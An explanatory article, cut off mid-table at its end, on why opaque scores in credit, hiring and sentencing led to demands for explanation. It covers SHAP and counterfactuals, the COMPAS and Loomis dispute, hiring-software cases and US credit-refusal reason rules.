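# Why decisions about hiring, credit and reoffending led to demands that AI systems explain themselves

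## How a score becomes a decision, and what counts as explaining it

Lenders, employers and courts often use scores to help them make decisions about people. Software turns recorded facts about a person, such as income, work history or past arrests, into a number that represents how likely they are to repay a loan, stay in a job for a long time or be arrested again. The decision-maker, such as a lender, then uses this score to grant or refuse what the person is seeking. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the practice as common in lending, hiring and online advertising, and as spreading into bail, immigration detention, child protection and welfare. Often nobody can explain to the decision subject, the person being scored, why they got that score. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to provide such explanations.

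People in the field do not all mean the same thing by "explanation". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter remark in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers agree that explainable AI matters, but that very few of them check what they are agreeing to.

### From records to a decision

Someone first has to choose what the system will predict. An employer may want "good workers", but *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that no software can predict that until someone replaces it with a measurable outcome. This outcome is called the target variable. If staff turnover is expensive, the employer might choose length of stay, an example from Kasirzadeh's *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019). More data cannot repair a poor target variable, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*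 (2021), because the model only gets better at predicting the flawed outcome.

A scoring model is trained on past cases. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The dataset records ten features of each borrower, including age, monthly income, debt ratio and earlier late payments, and whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, often measured by the average squared difference between the two. The result is a fixed rule that takes a new person's features and returns a score.

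Records of past cases are missing some outcomes. A lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and a court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have broken the law if released. Mitchell and colleagues use the usual name for this problem, selective labels, and warn that a model trained on such records can make errors about the kinds of people earlier decision-makers turned away.

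A score is not yet a decision. Even a fully automatic system needs a rule that turns one into the other, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) notes, such as a risk level below which a court releases defendants. The score at which the decision changes is the threshold, and it carries a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Chi and Birbil use a formula that makes the judgement visible. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of serious delinquency is p or higher. Among N applicants, let TP be the number it refuses who would indeed have fallen behind, and FP the number it refuses who would have paid. Then

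net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent, the last fraction is one ninth, so turning away nine good borrowers cancels the gain from avoiding one bad one. If p is 25 per cent, turning away three good borrowers cancels it. A lender cannot tell from the records of past loans which ratio is right.

In many settings, a judge or loan officer considers the score alongside other factors and can depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues add that a lender need not be limited to granting or refusing a loan, and could also offer a longer one at lower interest.

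### One refusal, worked through

Imagine a lender whose whole model fits on one line:

score = 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − debt ratio (in per cent) + 0.5 × months in the job

The lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 45 and 8 months in the job scores 60 − 45 + 4 = 19, so the lender refuses the application.

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. It is a toy example, but commercial credit scores have used the same kind of model. Fair Isaac, the company behind the American FICO score, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of this kind into a probability. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company cited interpretability as a motive.

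One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the output. The obvious shares are the three terms of the sum: income +60, debt ratio −45, months in the job +4. For a linear model, the popular attribution method SHAP instead multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) sets out. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 36, a debt ratio of 40 and 48 months in the job, and so scores 56.

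| Feature | Applicant | Weight × value | Average | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | +60 | 36 | −12 |
| Debt ratio | 45 | −45 | 40 | −5 |
| Months in the job | 8 | +4 | 48 | −20 |
| Sum | | 19 | | −37 |

The debt ratio is the only factor that lowers this applicant's score when contributions are measured from zero. When they are measured from the average, the short time in the job lowers the score most, and the debt ratio hardly matters. Both columns are correct arithmetic on the same rule, but the first explains why the score is 19 rather than 0, and the second why it is 19 rather than 56. A refusal letter that gave only the main reason would give a different one depending on which comparison its writer used.

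*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain features had certain values, and that the result would have been different if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. This avoids dividing up the score. For the applicant who is 11 points short, an income of 35.5 would have been enough, as would a debt ratio of 34, 30 months in the job, or a combination such as an income of 33 and a debt ratio of 40.

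Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal counterfactual to be the one that changes as little as possible, but they leave open how to measure "little" and suggest giving people several counterfactuals. In the example, nobody can say whether 5,500 euros a year is a smaller change than 22 months without deciding how to compare euros with months. The words "everything else unchanged" can also mislead. If this applicant moves to a new job that pays 35,500 euros a year, the months in the job drop to zero, the score is 26, and the lender refuses again.

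Both kinds of statement describe the lender's rule, and neither establishes that people with more months behind them repay *because* of those months. Lipton gives a medical example of how a weight can mislead anyone who reads it as a fact about the world. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

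### When nobody can read the rule

The refusal took only a few lines to explain because the formula was available, but applicants usually don't have it. A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave its output. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. First, a company may keep its method secret, either to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the score. COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score widely used in American courts, is opaque in this way. Second, the method may be open to inspection, but the people concerned may lack the expertise to read it. Third, the model may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. The source matters because publishing the formula ends the secrecy but doesn't make a complex model easier to follow.

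Deep neural networks are the standard example of a complex model. The features enter a first layer of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a non-linear function (one that may, for instance, stay at zero until the sum reaches a certain level) and sends the result to the next layer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the opacity of such models to their vast number of parameters, complicated designs and succession of non-linear steps. In a network, income no longer has a weight of its own, because it affects the output through many paths. An extra thousand euros adds two points to every applicant's score in the lender's formula, but here it may add two points to one applicant's score, leave another's unchanged and lower a third's, depending on their debts and other features.

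Even a small departure from a plain sum makes attribution harder. Suppose the lender adds ten points for applicants who earn more than 40,000 euros *and* have spent more than two years in the job. How many of those points are credited to income depends on the order in which the two conditions are met. If an applicant who meets neither condition gets the higher income first, the score doesn't change until they also have the time in the job, so time in the job is credited with all ten points. In the opposite order, income is credited with all ten. SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, averages over every possible order and would credit five points to each. This split is fair, but it is a convention and can't be found by inspecting the lender's rule.

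SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method explains the output after the model has produced it. Another post-hoc technique, which Lipton describes, fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. A counterfactual can be post-hoc too, since anyone who can query a model can vary the inputs until the output changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the simplified models to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation becomes inaccurate can use it safely, but a refused applicant lacks that knowledge.

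The computer scientist Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that it is a mistake to explain a complex model with a simpler account when much is at stake. The objection is that such accounts are not fully faithful, meaning that they do not always report what determined the output. If a simple account matched the complex model perfectly, nobody would need the complex model, so the account must sometimes be wrong. One that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Worse, an account can match the outputs and still name the wrong features. If most poor applicants in a city live in two districts, a rule about addresses might reproduce nearly all of a lender's refusals, even though the lender's formula does not use addresses. Rudin recommends that decision-makers use interpretable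 models from the start, and holds that they usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so when the data consist of meaningful features in a table.

A short statement about one applicant can be exactly true of a network without replacing it, so the argument about perfect matches does not apply to every explanation. For example, we can check the claim "with an income of 35.5 the score would have reached 30" by querying the network with that income. Rudin's objection does apply to simplified models that stand in for the network, and to attributions that people take for a record of the computation.

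Thackshanaramana paired models that made the same predictions and compared how SHAP ranked their features, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs, the two rankings agreed poorly (a rank correlation below 0.5), mostly where the models were of different types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees. An attribution may therefore describe its own model correctly and still depend on the developer's choice of model type, which the decision subject is not told about.

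No type of model is automatically interpretable. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The lender's formula is readable because it has three terms. Chi and Birbil keep their scorecard readable by using small whole-number weights and penalizing every feature it uses. They report that it performs competitively, but the rivals they list, such as logistic regression and decision trees, are also fairly simple models, so the result neither supports nor undermines Rudin's comparison with deep networks.

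### What there is to explain, and for whom

So far we have mostly been explaining one output, the 19. A person can also ask how the model treats applicants in general. The imaginary lender's formula answers that completely, but for a network, any answer short enough to read will be an approximation. A person can also ask about the design, including why the lender predicts repayment rather than, say, hardship to the borrower, why it records these three features, whose past loans it learned from, and why the threshold is 30. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) raises such questions about an invented job applicant, Nora, such as whether the system would have recommended her if the training data had used another standard of success, or if the employer had measured other things about her. Kasirzadeh argues that a full explanation has to address these design choices, which attributions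 and counterfactuals for Nora's case take as given.

Kasirzadeh's 2019 paper lists five aims behind the push for explainable AI. It mostly leaves out who holds them, but it is not hard to think of people who would hold each one.

- Acceptance: companies and governments that deploy these systems want the public to go along with the outcomes.
- Trust: people who have to act on a score, such as loan officers and judges, want grounds for relying on it, which should include grounds for overriding it when it is wrong.
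- Validation: developers and auditors want to check that the system works as intended.
- Accountability: the public, and the regulators and courts that act for it, want someone to answer for what the system does.
- Deliberation: everyone with a stake in the matter, decision subjects included, wants to be able to discuss whether using the system is justified in the first place.

This list only partly covers what a refused applicant might want from an explanation. Wachter and colleagues, who start from the person the decision is about, name three purposes: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Contesting fits fairly well under accountability, but learning what to change, which the literature calls recourse, does not obviously fit anywhere. In 2021 Kasirzadeh revised the list, leaving out validation and adding the removal of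 discrimination and the legitimation of AI in decision-making, but still did not include recourse.

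## The sentencing and hiring disputes that made explanation a public demand

The best-known dispute over an unexplained score concerns COMPAS, which predicts reoffending using a formula its owner keeps secret. The dispute began with a defendant's appeal in Wisconsin. Journalists who had obtained jail records in Florida then took it up, and statisticians still debate it. In hiring, applicants and campaigners have made similar complaints about software that ranks CVs and interviews.

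### What COMPAS scores, and from what

Northpointe, a company since renamed equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By early 2018 agencies had used it on more than a million offenders, according to the Dartmouth announcement *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It was originally designed to help prison and probation departments plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its report scores three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent offence. A separate part assesses needs such as housing or drug treatment.

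Northpointe has published the outline of the formula without the numbers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the version for violent offences, which amounts to

raw score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Each of the last three terms is a subscale that combines several answers from the questionnaire. The software then converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference group. A person who had the weights and the subscale rules could work out a score by hand, as with the imaginary lender's formula, but Northpointe treats both as trade secrets.

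Outsiders have disagreed about how many facts the score uses. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 article by the American investigative news organization ProPublica, describes scores derived from 137 questions. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company equivant calls a similar statement by academics seriously wrong, because most of the 137 answers are used to assess needs and not to calculate the risk score. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues consulted links each of the two reoffending scores to 26 questionnaire items and two ages.

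### Loomis's appeal

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

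Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He objected that he could not check the accuracy of its secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that COMPAS took his gender into account. His expert witness testified that the court did not know which state's population the software had compared him with.

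In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. On secrecy, the judges reasoned that he had seen everything the sentencing judge had seen. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any false answers. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the scores were too high. He could see his answers and the scores, but not how COMPAS calculated the scores from the answers.

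On the complaint about groups, the court accepted that letting the score decide the sentence would be a constitutional problem. It cited the state's own guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But it held that a judge may weigh such a score alongside other facts about the individual.

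Neither side in the Loomis case could prove how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state replied that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court decided that the dispute did not matter, because using gender in either way made predictions more accurate and Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender.

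The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits and carry five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates the scores.
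- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
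- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These cautions give a judge reasons to trust the score less, but no way to tell how much less or for which defendants. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She would have required sentencing judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

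Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. This is a counterfactual explanation of a human decision, and nobody can test it by removing the score and repeating the decision, as an auditor could with software. Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court in October 2016, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, and the court declined to hear it in June 2017.

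### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, ProPublica had published its own test of COMPAS, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. For the main comparison, the reporters used the 7,214 people for whom they had two years of records, and counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

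| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of these rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second and fourth rows. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

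Northpointe's reply relied on the last row. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge could interpret it the same way for black and white defendants. Outside researchers sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Both sets of figures come from the same table. Police had rearrested 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones, and when the rates differ like this, no imperfect score can equalize both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's across the two groups.

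According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the dataset left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake would barely change ProPublica's error rates, but it would lower the percentages in the last row, on which Northpointe relied. All the figures count arrests rather than offences, so if police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more.

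ProPublica also claimed that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after allowing for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Rudin and colleagues dispute this because COMPAS gives younger people much higher scores and black defendants in Broward County were younger on average. They say ProPublica's model assumes that scores fall in a straight line with age, but the published model sorts people into three age bands. Their objection still has some force, because people aged 26 and 44 fall into the same band, and an age difference between them could look like an effect of race.

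Anyone with the scores and a record of what happened next could calculate the error rates without the formula. But knowing the formula's weights would have done much to settle the argument about age and race.

### Whether the secret formula bought any accuracy

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS's predictions with those of untrained people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that they recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and the numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each prediction, they told the participant whether it was right. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a model that used only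 age and the number of previous convictions. In its response, equivant objected that they had not tested their model on an independent sample.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. When they asked instead about violent offences, which only 11 per cent of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time when told after each guess whether they were correct, and 60 per cent when not told. Judges rarely get such feedback. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence would also have been right 89 per cent of the time, so Lin and colleagues also measured how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. The algorithms ranked them better, especially when the descriptions included details such as employment and drug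 use.

Researchers from the earlier study contested these results, Scientific American reported. Their disagreement is about whether software predicts better than people, and it does not affect the finding that bears on secrecy. On the original Broward data, Lin and colleagues' own simple model was right 68 per cent of the time using only the five facts in the descriptions. Courts in that county could have used a public formula without losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues add that some interpretable models for reoffending are short enough for a judge to memorize.

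### Reconstructing the use of age, and finding errors

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from the Broward scores. In the published outline, the raw score falls linearly as age rises. At any given age, the lowest scores belong to people arrested for the first time who have the lowest possible value on every subscale. Their age and their age at first arrest are the same, so their scores can differ only because of age. If the outline were right, the lowest scores at each age would therefore lie on a straight line.

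The lowest scores at each age lie on a curve. For general reoffending, the estimated score falls by 0.056 points for each year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The inference depends on the data including minimum-risk people at nearly every age, and the researchers could check this only for the subscales they had data on. They concede that nobody outside the company can confirm their reconstruction. If it is correct, the official description of the software misled everyone who relied on it to analyse the software.

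Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the variation in COMPAS scores that remained after the effect of age was subtracted. Either the records analyzed were incomplete, or COMPAS gives more weight than people would expect to answers about work, education and drugs.

They also found people with long records and the lowest possible scores. One man with a history of cocaine trafficking and felony battery had a score of 1. Age is the only factor in the published outline that lowers a score, so they suspect that someone entered the wrong data or left some out. If 1 per cent of answers were wrong, independently of one another, about three in four of the 137-answer forms would contain at least one mistake. About one in four would contain a mistake that could affect a given score, since the documentation links 28 inputs to each score. They therefore overstate the problem when they suggest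 that an error rate of even 1 per cent could put several wrong entries on almost every form.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had refused to release him. He could prove the error but not that it had changed his score, and the decision stood. His case casts doubt on the Wisconsin court's assumption that defendants are sufficiently protected if they can check the answers.

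Errors also occur with simple scoring systems that anyone can inspect. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into one such system, a court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander. But people can trace such a mistake afterwards when they can redo the calculation.

*Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, reports that judges and parole boards have come to rely more on risk scores over the past decade, both to set the length of sentences and to decide on early release. Wisconsin's court had ruled out using them to set the length of a sentence. The article also infers from ProPublica's error rates that white reoffenders received lighter sentences, but the data cannot show this because they contain pretrial scores and arrests, not sentences. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues (2024) studied confinement in Broward County and found that using COMPAS had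 reduced it for every group but widened the gap between black and white defendants.

### Hiring: from Amazon's experiment to an audit law

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* that employers mostly use automated scoring early in recruitment, before anyone meets the candidate, and often for jobs that attract many applicants. A rejected applicant may therefore never speak to a person who could give a reason.

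Amazon's attempt to automate the rating of job applicants became the standard warning about hiring software. Reuters reported in October 2018, citing people familiar with the project, that the company began building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Engineers trained it on CVs received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 they had noticed that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They made the software neutral to those terms but could not be sure it wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

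HireVue, an American company, used to score recorded video interviews partly by analysing the candidate's face. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing among other things that candidates could not know how the company arrived at its scores. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, though it continued to score what candidates said. It said that language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added much.

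New York City was the first American city to regulate automated hiring tools, with a law passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. Employers must also tell candidates in advance that they will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses, but they do not have to explain any candidate's result.

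Evidence of compliance has been scarce. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring decisions to be covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one likely violation. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

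### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, let him pursue the argument that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

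The case has since centred on age. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to proceed on behalf of other applicants. His proposed group was everyone aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin said the critical issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. A rule that looks neutral has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using that theory to enforce civil rights laws, which leaves more of the enforcement to private suits.

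Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no such claim, citing two federal appeals courts that agree, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, cautions against reading much into the order, because at that stage a court only asks whether the complaint's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

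On 22 June Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The ruling covers applicants across the country, according to Miller's *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026). In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims. After more than three years, no court has decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

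### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results in July. The tests, described in its *Technical Annex* (2026), used free trial accounts and ten identical listings for each of two jobs, legal officer and technologist, all copied from the group's past vacancies. Ten invented candidates, all with the same CV, each applied to one listing.

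Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria scored the same legal officer CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group then set a threshold of 6, below which the platform was supposed to reject candidates, so the same applicant could pass or fail by chance. The platform also sorted candidates inconsistently, rejecting only two of several technologist candidates who scored 2.83. In 16 video interviews with the same scripted answers, scores for the legal officer job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist CVs a match of 28 per cent.

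Both platforms preferred CVs written by ChatGPT, even one with a bracketed placeholder instead of a degree. Privacy International calls this favouritism towards AI, but also suggests that the platforms may simply have rewarded matching words, because the group had generated those CVs from the wording of the job advertisement.

The platforms partly explained each score for these imaginary jobs with a written summary, but the summaries differed between identical candidates. One summary, for a legal officer candidate who scored 7 out of 10, cited too little experience and a lack of depth in human rights and legal advocacy. Neither platform showed how it calculated a score from a CV. When the researchers added a language requirement to a job on Manatal, a candidate's match rose from 60 to 70 per cent, although the CV mentioned no language qualifications.

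Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that scores may vary, and replied that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since updated its models and now lets recruiters override scores. Manatal did not respond. The trial covered only two platforms and two jobs, so it cannot show how common such variation is elsewhere.

### Which complaints an explanation could have met

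An explanation addresses the complaint about secrecy more directly than the others. Loomis could have learned from the weights whether his gender counted against him. An applicant on Workday's platform would first need to know whether software had scored the application at all, and then on what basis.

Northpointe could have shown Rodríguez whether the error mattered, without revealing its weights, by running the software again with the corrected answer. This method fails for the CV tests because an unchanged CV can score 5.5 on one run and 7.23 on another. Telling a candidate "with two more years of experience you would have scored 6" therefore means little. Only repeated runs reveal this inconsistency, and a candidate who applies once sees a single score with a plausible summary.

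One person's explanation generally does not reveal bias. A woman who is told she was rejected for lack of experience cannot tell whether the tool passes men with the same experience. To detect bias, ProPublica, the New York auditors and Mobley's lawyers all need outcomes for large numbers of people. Explanations become useful once someone suspects a problem. Amazon's engineers, for example, found words that their software penalized, but could not be sure they had found them all.

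In several of these cases, it was unclear who was responsible for the result. Talenteria says employers remain responsible for decisions, but employers may know no more about the score than the applicant does. Explaining how the software reached a score does not establish whether the vendor or the employer must correct it, which Mobley is asking a court to decide.

Full disclosure would not have answered Loomis's objection to being sentenced on group data. Even if he had known every weight in the risk score, he could still have asked why other people's reoffending should count in his sentence, and an answer would have to justify the procedure.

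## The duty to state reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Americans who apply for credit have had a right to an explanation for a refusal since the 1970s, a right that New York's hiring law does not give rejected candidates. A lender that turns down an application must give its main reasons, whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network produced the decision. Lenders first had to turn scores into reasons when a score was still a simple sum of points.

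### What Congress wanted from reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress amended it in 1976 to add race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and to require lenders to state reasons when they refuse credit. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, until the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a set of amendments discussed below, recounts this history.

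A Senate committee argued in a 1976 report that lenders would be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they had to explain refusals. The committee also expected the reasons to be useful to refused applicants, who might learn that they had changed jobs too recently or already owed too much. If the lender had relied on wrong information, the applicant would have a chance to correct it.

Each of these purposes requires different information in the notice. A stated reason deters discrimination only if it is the real one, even when that is awkward to admit. Applicants need to know what the lender believed about them in order to correct a mistake, and they need to know how much would have been enough for approval in order to do better next time. Congress therefore had recourse in mind in 1976, although Kasirzadeh's lists of the aims of explanation leave it out.

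### What the notice has to contain

The lender must either send its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a phrase that the CFPB (2024) quotes in a circular on AI lending. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens one customer's terms.

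A lender does not have to explain why a factor bears on repayment. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender only has to name that factor in the notice, even if the applicant finds it puzzling. The European Union's highest court has required more explanation in recent credit cases.

The CFPB supplies a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a blank line for others. Ticking the nearest reason does not satisfy Regulation B if the lender used a different one. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick "insufficient credit references". Vague notices were a problem long before AI. In 1983, a federal appeals court found in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* that it was inadequate to tell a refused car buyer only that his credit references were insufficient.

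A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, often requires another list. If the lender used a credit score based on a consumer report, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four, in order of their effect. The CFPB notes that this list does not replace the one required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender may consider more than a purchased credit score. Such scores usually leave out income, for instance, so their key factors would not explain a refusal based on low income.

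### From a scorecard to reason codes

A scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each feature and adds them up. The imaginary lender's formula is a small one. To get from a scorecard to a notice, a lender goes through four steps:

1. It notes how many points the applicant got for each feature.
2. It chooses a comparison, such as the points that the average applicant gets for the same feature.
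3. It subtracts one from the other and ranks the features by how far the applicant fell short.
4. It takes the largest shortfalls, usually up to four, and prints a standard phrase for each. Lenders number these phrases so that software can produce the notices, and call the numbers reason codes.

Only the second step requires judgement. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with the average points of either all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

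Suppose the imaginary lender had to follow these rules when it refused the applicant who scored 19. Its average applicant had an income of 40 thousand euros, a debt ratio of 35 and 24 months in the job. An applicant who barely passed had an income of 32 thousand euros, a debt ratio of 38 and 8 months in the job.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference in score | Applicant just approved | Difference in score |
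|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −20 | 32 | −4 |
| Debt ratio | 45 | 35 | −10 | 38 | −7 |
| Months in the job | 8 | 24 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total score | 19 | 57 | −38 | 30 | −11 |

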